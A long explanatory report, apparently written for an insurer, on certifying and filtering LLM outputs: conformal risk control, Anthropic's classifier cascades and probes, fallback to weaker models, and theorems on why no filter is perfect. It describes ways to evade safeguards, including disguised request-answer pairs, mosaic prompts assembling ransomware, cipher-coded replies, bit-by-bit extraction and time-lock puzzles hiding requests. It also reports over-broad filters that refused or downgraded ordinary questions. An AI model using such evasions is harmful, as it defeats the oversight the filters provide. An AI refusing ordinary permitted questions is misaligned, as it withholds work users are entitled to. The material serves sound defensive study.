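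Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, takes another route. The software starts at the strictest threshold and works down. At each step it computes an upper limit on the error rate among released answers,

upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

where m is the number of labelled answers released at that threshold and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. It stops at the first threshold whose upper limit exceeds the target, and uses the one before it.

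With δ = 0.1 and a target of 10%, suppose one threshold releases 500 labelled answers, of which 20 are wrong. The upper limit on the error rate is 0.040 + 0.055 = 0.095, so the threshold passes. The next threshold releases 600, of which 36 are wrong. Its limit is 0.060 + 0.050 = 0.110, so the software stops and keeps the previous threshold. The insurer can then be 90% confident that at most 10% of released answers are wrong, as long as its traffic stays the same.

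Even if every released answer were right, certifying a 1% error rate with this formula would take about 15,000 labels. An exact binomial calculation needs only 230, so a small company may be able to certify such a strict target only with the exact calculation.

Some guards answer only yes or no, which leaves no threshold to adjust. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues adjust the guard's prompt instead in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026). One of their methods generates 20 versions of the prompt and uses the exact binomial calculation to put an upper bound on each version's miss rate, correcting for testing 20 at once. Among the versions whose bound is low enough, it keeps the one that lets through the most harmless text.

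One test of this method used replies that might disclose sensitive information, with a target of missing at most 30% of violations. The chosen prompt missed 15% and passed 97% of harmless replies. For replies that might leak the system prompt, it missed 21% of violations and passed 78% of harmless replies. Both results met the target, but an insurer would be unlikely to accept a filter that may miss 30% of violations. In tests of prompt injection with a 10% target, the same method could not certify any prompt for GPT-5.4 mini.

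### The minimum share to withhold

Sometimes no method can meet a target without withholding many answers. Let μ be the model's error rate before any filtering, and p the share of answers the system releases. Errors among released answers can make up at most αp of the total. The withheld answers make up 1 − p, and at most all of them are wrong. Therefore

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

and rearranging gives

share withheld = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

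Kotte's example is a large open model that finds names in news text with an error rate of μ = 0.24. To reduce the error rate among released answers to α = 0.10, the system must withhold at least 0.14 / 0.90, or 15.6%, of its answers. At that minimum, it would withhold 156 of 1,000 answers and release 844, of which 84 would be wrong.

This minimum assumes a perfect score that withholds only wrong answers. If a share q of the withheld answers is wrong, the system has to withhold a fraction (μ − α) / (q − α) of all its answers. With q = 0.5, that is 35%. With q = 0.24, the score is no better than chance, and the system has to withhold every answer. A better score can bring the system closer to 15.6%, but only a more accurate model can lower that minimum.

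Kotte tested 179 combinations of model, dataset and score, each at four targets between 5% and 20%, for a total of 716 configurations. The formula above certified 51 of them. A more powerful test, which works like a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is too high, certified 80, or 11.2%. Most of the successes were on easy tasks, such as turning text into a fixed data format, where models erred about 3% of the time. Of the 628 configurations in which errors varied most from one answer to the next, the best test certified 8.

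Kotte attributes the failures mainly to high error rates, and the minimum supports this. The way the software searches may also contribute. Under the simple formula, a threshold that releases fewer than 150 labelled answers can't pass a 10% target even if all of them are right. If the strictest threshold releases so few, the search ends before it reaches any other. The certificates Kotte obtained were reliable, though. With the best test, only 1 of 409 broke its target on held-out data from the same source.

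With the target relaxed to 40%, the best method certified 28% of the configurations for finding names and 13% of those for answering questions. An insurer might use such a system to sort its post, but not to tell customers the excess on their policies.

### When the traffic changes

A certificate applies only to the kind of data used to produce it. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for instance setting them on trivia questions and applying them to questions people had typed into a search engine. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each released answer also failed in 14 of the 16, whatever its step size.

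These were hard transfers, because the models got between 40% and 84% of the new answers wrong. Meeting a 10% target would have meant withholding at least 33% to 82% of all the new answers. Adjusting the threshold helped a good deal under milder changes. When Kotte split datasets by document order to imitate gradual drift, the adjustment cut the share of configurations that missed the target from 60% to 4%.

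A third method stayed within the target on all 16 transfers by withholding answers whenever it lacked evidence that releasing them was safe. But it requires feedback on whether each answer was right, including the withheld ones. Kotte proves that under arbitrary change no method can guarantee the target using feedback on released answers alone, unless it releases nothing. The insurer could provide the feedback where software can look up the true answer, as with the status of a claim. For other questions, staff would have to check the withheld answers too.

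A system can also keep its error rate within a promised limit by answering almost nothing. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore certify both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of questions answered. If the software can't establish both, it issues no certificate. Of 1,024 simulated settings, it certified 583 when it was given the exact difference between the new questions and the old, and only 8 when it had to estimate that difference. None of these certificates was wrong. When the researchers moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news, the software didn't issue a certificate.

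The insurer's traffic changes whenever it sells a new product or rewrites a contract. Before relying on an old threshold, it can have staff label a few hundred new answers and compute μ. If μ is above the target, the formula gives the amount the assistant would have to withhold. Attackers are a separate problem because they choose their messages after seeing what gets through. Jawad and colleagues state that their certificate covers neither attackers who adapt nor a change of judge model.

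### Removing claims and choosing between answers

Withholding a whole reply because of one doubtful sentence wastes the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed removing only the doubtful claims. Their software splits an answer into claims and scores each one. For each answer whose claims have already been labelled true or false, it finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, it sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. A new answer from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering.

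With GPT-4, this raised the share of entirely correct biographies from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims. But an empty answer counts as correct, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict targets often left answers empty or uninformative. The guarantee also failed when the new data differed from the labelled data or included distracting material. Small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

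Removing claims poses another danger for the insurer. Suppose the assistant writes "Your contract covers burst pipes. It excludes pipes that you knew were damaged." If the second sentence gets a low score, the filter deletes it. The remaining sentence is true, but the customer no longer learns of the exclusion.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, leave each answer whole and calibrate a score threshold for the answers the system may choose. The model writes 20 answers to the same question. The software scores each claim in an answer, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the scores. Three claims with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give the answer a score of 0.405. The system discards answers below the threshold, then picks at random from the rest and a fixed "I don't know".

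The fixed reply starts with 10% of the probability, and the 20 answers share the other 90%. If all 20 pass, the system abstains 10% of the time. If five pass, their combined share is 22.5%, so it abstains with probability 0.1 / 0.325, or 31%. If none passes, it always abstains. The system therefore usually gives a full answer to an easy question but often abstains on a hard one.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared this sampling method with claim removal, using Llama 3.3 70B, and both methods met their targets. On mathematics problems, claim removal left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%, since a proof with a missing step may not support its conclusion. The solutions that sampling released became more complete as the target rose. On biographies, sampling also released more complete and helpful answers than claim removal, but it abstained more often. Claim removal scored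 higher when the language model acting as judge scored refusals too. The biographies that sampling released were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim.

Sampling seems better suited to explanations of a contract, where one sentence limits another, and claim removal to lists of separate facts such as opening hours. Sampling also takes far more computation because it requires 20 answers for each question. *C-SafeGen* (2026) instead uses a guard to check each claim as the model generates it, and the system can try again when the guard flags one. The method places a conformal limit on the risk that the final text is unsafe.

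### Combining several scores

The insurer might have a token probability, a stated confidence and a groundedness score for the same answer. A simple way to combine them is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score from labelled answers and turns the weighted sum into a probability of error. The insurer must set the threshold using different answers from those used to learn the weights. Otherwise the combined score will look better than it is, and the conformal guarantee will no longer hold.

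Bachar and colleagues combined token probabilities and stated confidence with two labels that the model could choose instead of a verdict, one for missing evidence and one for an unclear policy. For GPT-4o mini on text, the chance of ranking a correct verdict above a wrong one rose from 84% to 93%. On a set of videos, results varied by model, and that chance fell from 75% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The labels are also useful on their own, because missing evidence calls for an experienced reviewer and an unclear policy calls for a better rule.

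Kotte found much less benefit from combining scores. The ranking improved in 23 of 34 cases, but the average gain across all 34 was only 0.4 percentage points. Combining scores never allowed the system to certify a configuration that it couldn't certify with a single score.

Combining scores helps less when they fail on the same cases. Suppose two guards each miss 10% of violations, and the system withholds a reply if either one flags it. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of violations. If the misses have a correlation of 0.4, both miss

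0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.046

or 4.6%. Meanwhile, the second guard adds false alarms of its own, which are costly when violations are rare.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to what a groundedness check does. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

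k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Adding more such judges can't raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On a second dataset, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases, so the insurer shouldn't treat a unanimous panel as proof.

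Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered little of the loss. The insurer would probably gain more by combining checks that work in different ways. There is no reason to expect a program that compares a claim number with the customer's record to fail on the same replies as a language model that looks for promises.

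## What does it take to run filters on every reply in production?

A company that filters every reply spends most of that compute checking harmless ones, because nearly all replies are harmless. The filter therefore has to use little compute and rarely flag harmless replies. Anthropic described one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025 and again after a redesign in January 2026, so readers can compare its compute use and errors before and after. In both papers, the system's main job is to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

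### The first version

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden content includes acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the permitted content, a classifier could easily learn to treat any mention of chemicals as suspect.

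A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes requests and replies for the entries on both sides. Software then translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites some of them in the style of known attacks. Anthropic adds harmless text from contractors and trains two classifiers on the mixture. The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier checks the reply as it is generated. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

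Anthropic's published results from human testing and its low refusal rate come from two different sets of classifiers. For the first set, a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. The second set, a pair of classifiers that needed less computation, was tested only with automated attacks. It refused over 95% of those attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. This pair raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, and added 23.7% to the computation.

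One participant seemed to have beaten the prototype, but the classifier had flagged the reply correctly. A fault in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through. That is about 80 words, enough for the insurer's assistant to make several promises. An insurer should test the whole path from the model to the customer's screen, not just the classifier.

### Judging the reply together with its prompt

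Separate classifiers for requests and replies can miss an attack described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which attackers disguise a request and its answer so that neither looks harmful on its own. The disguises also made the answers worse. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with another. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

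The proposed remedy is an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first and then the reply as it is generated, a batch of tokens at a time, reusing its earlier computation.

The insurer has the same blind spot even if nobody attacks it. A customer asks, "So you'll pay if I order the floor today?" and the assistant answers, "Yes, that's right." The question is harmless and the answer alone doesn't promise anything, so a guard has to check them together to detect the promise.

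Anthropic's exchange classifier took 50% more computation than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now read the replies.

### The cost of a cascade

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small screening classifier reads every exchange, and a larger main classifier reads only those that the screener flags. If running the main classifier on everything costs 1, the screener costs c, and the screener passes on a share e of the traffic, then

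total cost = c + e

Anthropic's screener is about a third of the size of the main classifier and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade therefore uses about 43% of the compute that the main classifier would use alone (0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433), and the screener accounts for 77% of that (0.333 / 0.433).

A false alarm by the screener does little damage because it only sends the exchange to the main classifier. A miss is more serious because the main classifier never checks the exchange. If the screener flags 98% of forbidden replies and the main classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%. Anthropic therefore set the screener's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its test data.

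The whole system took 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. A newer main classifier and faster software account for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives. The screener used 77% of the remaining computation, so eliminating the main classifier's computation entirely would have saved less than a quarter, and any larger saving had to come from the screener.

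### Probes, and why they average their scores

The model being guarded already computes thousands of activations for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

z_t = w · a_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

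A probe's score can jump at a single odd token, such as the name of a poison in a history lesson. During training, the researchers therefore average the score over the last 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose 15 harmless tokens score −4 each and one odd token scores 6. Judged alone, the odd token would have a 0.998 probability of harm, and the system would stop the reply. The average of all 16 scores is (−60 + 6) / 16 = −3.4, which gives a probability of 0.03. If the high scores continue, the average rises above zero at the seventh such token, so averaging only briefly delays the response to harmful text. In use, the probe keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, which has much the same effect and requires storing only one number.

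Another problem in training is that each example has one label for the whole exchange, though a harmful and a harmless exchange may open with the same innocent sentence. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 0.5 throughout that sentence, since half the examples containing it are labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token in proportion to e^z̄, so a token whose average z̄ is 2 counts about 150 times as much as one whose average is −3. Training then concentrates on the part of a harmful exchange where the harm shows, and on the probe's worst false alarm in a harmless exchange, which is the one that would have cut off the reply.

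On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe stopped more harmful replies than the screening classifier and almost as many as the main one. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it works better as a screener than as the final judge. In the finished system, the probe reads everything and escalates doubtful exchanges to the main classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

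z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the result is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so the classifier's evidence against flagging the exchange narrowly outweighs the probe's evidence for it. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to fail on different exchanges. Two separate classifiers agreed more closely, and combining them brought only a modest gain. The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons on the same attacks they used to measure the gain, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier, so the overlap probably matters little.

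The probe takes almost no computation and escalated about 5.5% of live traffic. The formula therefore gives a total computation of about 0 + 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction. The finished system takes about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier.

### Results of the attacks

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Each attacker tried to find one method that would work on eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

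| System | Vulnerabilities | Test queries | Per thousand queries | Relative computation | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

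The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The counts can't show that the final system is more robust than the exchange classifier. The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic changed half the questions and the rewards partway through, and the systems guarded different Claude models. The saving in computation is much better established than the gain in robustness.

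Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that worked on all eight questions for the two-stage cascade. Experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty programme finds such a method therefore depends partly on who is looking, so the bounty hunters' failure to find one for the final system doesn't show that none exists.

### Trial runs on live traffic

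Before turning a filter on, its operator can run it in shadow mode, where it scores real traffic and records what it would have done without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

The paper compares this refusal rate with the first version's 0.38%. But when the old design was rebuilt for the paper's own comparison, it refused only 0.073% of live requests, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the new architecture. The last step, from the cascade to the probe, raised the rate slightly, from 0.036%.

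A flag rate of 0.05% also means that at most 0.05% of requests are wrongly refused. That limit applies to traffic as a whole, so the rate for one group of users could be higher. If biologists sent 1% of the requests and received all the flags, the system would refuse 5% of theirs.

A trial like this lets the insurer learn how many false alarms to expect before they affect customers. It can run a new filter for a week and have staff read the flagged replies. Misses are harder to find. If one reply in 1,000 is forbidden and the filter catches 95% of those, as in the earlier example, only about one passed reply in 20,000 contains a violation. Staff who read 500 passed replies at random would almost certainly find none. They would learn more by reading replies that scored just below the threshold and by testing the filter on promises they had written themselves.

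### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Refusing a flagged request leaves a legitimate user without an answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it instead sent most flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user about the switch. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic had set them to be cautious and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

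Some of the flags were correct, so that figure isn't a false alarm rate. A session also contains many requests, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above. If each request had a 0.05% chance of triggering the filter, a session of 20 requests would have about a 1% chance. Fable 5's filters still look much broader than the weapons filter, and Anthropic later confirmed that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

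A journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a reply from the weaker model, though the question worked normally soon afterwards. SecurityBrief US quotes a security practitioner whose team found that legitimate prompts triggered the filters "significantly more" often than 5%, and that terms from routine defensive work frequently set them off. Unsurprisingly, the security team had a worse experience than the average user.

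The fallback probably made such broad filters tolerable. In the earlier cost example, with a false alarm at £10 and a miss at £490, the best threshold was 0.02. If a fallback answer cut the cost of a false alarm to £1, the threshold would drop to 1 / 491, or about 0.002, and the filter would flag more harmless requests. Anthropic calls a fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is plausible for most questions, but Anthropic gives no measurement of user satisfaction.

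Anthropic then tightened its cybersecurity filters and loosened its biology filters. At the end of June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described a new classifier that blocks one reported way around the cybersecurity filters in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Most of the earlier fallbacks must therefore have been for requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer once its classifier could distinguish them from the rest. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

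The probe-then-classifier design had meanwhile spread beyond weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the same design for cybersecurity, with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch but more than Opus 5. It also reports that falling back to a weaker model made behaviour slightly worse on several measures in about 720 simulated investigations per model. This was because the weaker model, though it could give less dangerous help, was also less well aligned with Anthropic's intended values.

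A switch can also hide what the user is getting. At launch, Anthropic planned not to tell users when it degraded Fable 5's answers to some requests about developing advanced language models. After an outcry, it made these interventions visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Visible switching still hinders testing. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

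An insurer that rents such a model has to plan for these switches. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers versions up to Fable 5.2, explains that the checks also cover files and search results, so a document the customer never typed can trigger a switch. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. Developers who use the model through the API, the interface for other software, have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a response that looks successful but has a stop reason marking the block. Software that ignores the stop reason could show the customer an empty reply.

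### How far this carries over to the insurer

Falling back to a weaker model works for Anthropic because that model is less able to help someone build weapons, so its answer is safer even when the filter was right. But a model needs no special ability to promise that an insurer will pay for a floor, and a weaker one may be more likely to do so. The insurer should therefore fall back to something more restricted, such as a program that quotes the relevant clause and tells the customer that a claims handler will decide.

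Anthropic's test of success is also more forgiving than the insurer's would be. Someone building a weapon needs many detailed and correct answers, so a filter can miss a few fragments and still succeed, but for the insurer one short sentence is a complete violation. A low rate of vulnerabilities per thousand attacks is also weak evidence of how many ordinary promises a similar filter would miss, because most of those would come from the assistant's own mistakes rather than from attacks.

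The insurer is also unlikely to see such a low flag rate. Few people ask a chatbot about anything close to chemical weapons, so a screener can clear most traffic easily. The insurer's harmless replies often resemble promises, so its screener would have to escalate far more of them. If the screener costs a third as much as the main classifier and escalates 40% of replies, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.40, or 73% of running the main classifier on everything. If the screener escalates more than 67%, the cascade costs more than using the main classifier alone. The insurer can measure the escalation rate in a shadow run before it commits to a cascade.

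If the insurer rents its model, it would have to screen with patterns or a small classifier instead of a probe. Its bill would also be smaller than Anthropic's, so a saving that makes a filter viable for millions of users may not cover the cost of the insurer's engineering time.

Other parts of the design transfer well. A classifier that judges the answer together with the question would catch promises that no output-only filter can find. The insurer has too few labelled promises to train on, but a language model can write thousands of synthetic promises and near-promises from a page of rules. Staff would still have to check a sample of the labels and test the classifier on real replies, because customers write less tidily than language models.

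The insurer would also need people to maintain the filter. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards, and it was still correcting the filters months later. It also began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false alarms and new attacks. The insurer would need far fewer staff for a rule about promises, but it would still need stored replies to learn from its filter's mistakes. If it redacts those logs, it should remove the names but keep the wording of each promise.

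## Can any filter be perfect?

Anthropic was still correcting Fable 5's filters months after the launch. Could enough work eventually produce a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one? In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call such a filter exact and prove when one can exist.

### The theorem and its proof

If a language model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can take any text and correctly determine in finite time whether it breaks the policy. This condition depends only on the policy, so a larger guard model or better training data can't make an exact filter possible for an undecidable policy.

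Formally, let B be the set of forbidden texts, and let F(u, w) be 1 if the filter blocks text w in reply to prompt u, and 0 if it passes it. The filter is exact if

F(u, w) = 1 if and only if w ∈ B

for every prompt u and every text w that the model can produce in reply to u.

If the policy is decidable, the filter can run the deciding algorithm on each reply. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact filter and wants to know whether a text w breaks the policy. They can try prompts and random seeds in a fixed order until the model produces w, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every text. They then run the filter on w and the prompt that produced it, and get the right verdict because the filter is exact. The search and the filter together are therefore an algorithm that decides the policy.

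If the policy is undecidable, every filter gets infinitely many texts wrong. If a filter failed on only 50 texts, a programmer could make it exact by adding those 50 as exceptions, but no filter can be exact for an undecidable policy. So a filter with no misses must block infinitely many permitted texts.

### Harmful programs and the halting problem

The standard example of an undecidable question is whether a given program will ever stop, known as the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always answer correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

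The same limit applies to a filter for harmful programs. For any program Q, we can write a new one that simulates Q and, if Q stops, deletes the insurer's customer records. The new program does harm exactly when Q stops, so a filter that could always tell whether a program is harmful would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. Amer and colleagues prove a version for the actions a program performs while it runs.

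*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still unresolved when the paper appeared in November 2026, so nobody could certify the program as safe, even though its code is easy to read.

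Running a harmful program for long enough will reveal the harm, but no amount of running can prove a program safe, because its next step could be harmful.

Amer and colleagues apply their theorem to several kinds of policy.

| What the policy forbids | Can an exact filter exist? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases on a fixed list | Yes | A pattern matcher can settle the question in one pass through the text |
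| False statements about whole numbers that use only addition | Yes | A known algorithm decides all of them |
| False statements about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication | No | By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can list exactly the true ones |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No | The filter would solve the halting problem |
| Messages that lead a perfect follower of instructions to do harm | No | The follower would carry out any program that the message described |

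Frost's filter for pairs of patterns belongs in the first row. The last row applies only to an imaginary reader with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues write that it is "not a theorem about persuasion".

The insurer's rule against promises fits none of these rows, because the theorem assumes a precisely defined set of forbidden texts and the insurer doesn't have one yet. Lawyers could disagree about whether "Claims like yours are usually paid within ten days" is a promise. The filter's errors come mostly from the rule's vague wording and from imperfect classifiers, and better rules and classifiers can reduce them.

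Training the model instead of filtering its output doesn't avoid the limit. Amer and colleagues prove that for any model that never writes a harmful program, there are infinitely many safe programs it can't write.

### Finite replies and time limits

Real replies have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them. The theorem therefore no longer rules out an exact filter, since a table could list the right verdict for each reply. But nobody could write out that table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ replies of 100 tokens.

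No single general method can build the right filter for every length limit when the policy is undecidable. If one could, anyone could decide whether a text was forbidden by building the filter for texts of that length and running it. An exact filter for a particular system may still be practical.

A time limit also makes the question about programs decidable. If the insurer stops every program after a million steps, a checker can run the program in isolation for that many steps and see whether it does harm. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and much faster than this on every program. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

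Pérez-Acle tried this against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven, including one that ran programs for half the time, were wrong at every limit about the programs written to defeat them.

Ordinary programs were much easier to filter. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Among the harmful programs with 24 instructions, the longest length, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 128-step test missed no harmful programs of any length. Random instructions are a poor model of the code that people or language models write, but the result suggests that undecidability matters mainly when someone tries to defeat the filter.

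### Guards and monitors

In Amer and colleagues' terms, a guard judges a text before anyone uses it. A monitor observes a running program and can stop each action before it takes effect. A monitor can sometimes be exact even when no guard can be.

Suppose the insurer's assistant can write and run small programs, and the policy forbids any payment that a claims handler hasn't approved. A guard that reads the code can't always predict whether the program will eventually send such a payment. A monitor avoids this problem by checking for approval each time the program tries to pay someone and refusing the payment if there is none. It prevents every forbidden payment and never stops a program that follows the policy.

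The guarantee holds only if the insurer can define the forbidden actions exactly and the monitor can observe and stop every action. If the assistant can also pay through a second system that the monitor doesn't cover, the guarantee fails. Amer and colleagues conclude that, when these conditions hold, it is better to control an agent's actions at the edge of the system than to judge the text that requests them. OpenAI effectively recommends the same thing when it advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

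A monitor has no such advantage when the text itself does the damage. Sending a reply is also an action, but to stop a promise the monitor would have to determine whether the reply contains one, which is the same problem the guard had. This is also true of a program that only writes a file, if the harm is in the file's contents. The insurer can therefore enforce its payment rule exactly, but its rule about promises still depends on interpreting language.

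Another option is to accept only texts that are easy to check. Pérez-Acle cites the Linux verifier for kernel extensions, which admits a program only if it can prove the program safe and so rejects some safe ones. The operator needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. For questions about whether a claim will succeed, the insurer could restrict the assistant to thirty approved sentences. This would block many harmless replies, but perhaps none that customers need.

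### Permitted pieces and coded replies

Even a filter that judges every reply correctly can release a forbidden text in pieces. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call this a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. A user can request each component in a separate conversation, where it looks like an ordinary programming task, and then assemble the components. A filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives the whole program.

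A user can extract a forbidden text one bit at a time even if the system permits only two replies. If the insurer's assistant answered "yes" or "no" to questions about the neighbour's surname, 20 questions could pick out one surname from a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A redactor would find no personal data in any single answer.

The attack often requires knowledge that the user may not have. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user who must already know how to order the letters learns nothing new from a model that supplies them one at a time.

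They also consider a user who tells the model to encode its replies with a cipher. For any harmless reply, there is some cipher that would turn a forbidden text into that reply. If a coded version of a forbidden text also counts as forbidden, and the filter doesn't know which ciphers the user can reverse, any reply could be forbidden. The filter must then block everything or nothing, even when replies have a maximum length. This is consistent with Amer and colleagues' result for finite replies, which assumes a fixed set of forbidden texts that doesn't depend on what the reader can decode.

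The argument assumes that the model applies the cipher accurately and that the filter judges only the output. It doesn't apply to a filter that also considers the user's instructions, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's exchange classifier is one such filter, but mosaic prompts can still defeat filters of this kind. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat the problem as one of computer security and control which users and sources can reach which data and tools. If these controls keep a surname from reaching the assistant, no series of questions can extract it.

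### Filters that nobody can compute in time

An exact filter may exist and still take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show this with time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. To solve one, a computer starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The answer is

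r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes. Whoever chose the primes p and q has a shortcut, because they can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

With p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, n is 33 and the exponent is 1,024. Someone who doesn't know the primes does ten squarings. The puzzle's maker divides 1,024 by 2 × 10 = 20, keeps the remainder 4, and gets the answer, 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is too large to factor and t can be in the billions. Cryptographers assume no other shortcut exists.

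An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request. The attacker starts with a program that writes ordinary prompts, using random numbers to choose the words, and replaces those numbers with the puzzle and an encrypted request. These look just as random, so the prompt still reads like an ordinary one. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. If a filter runs much faster than the model, it can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

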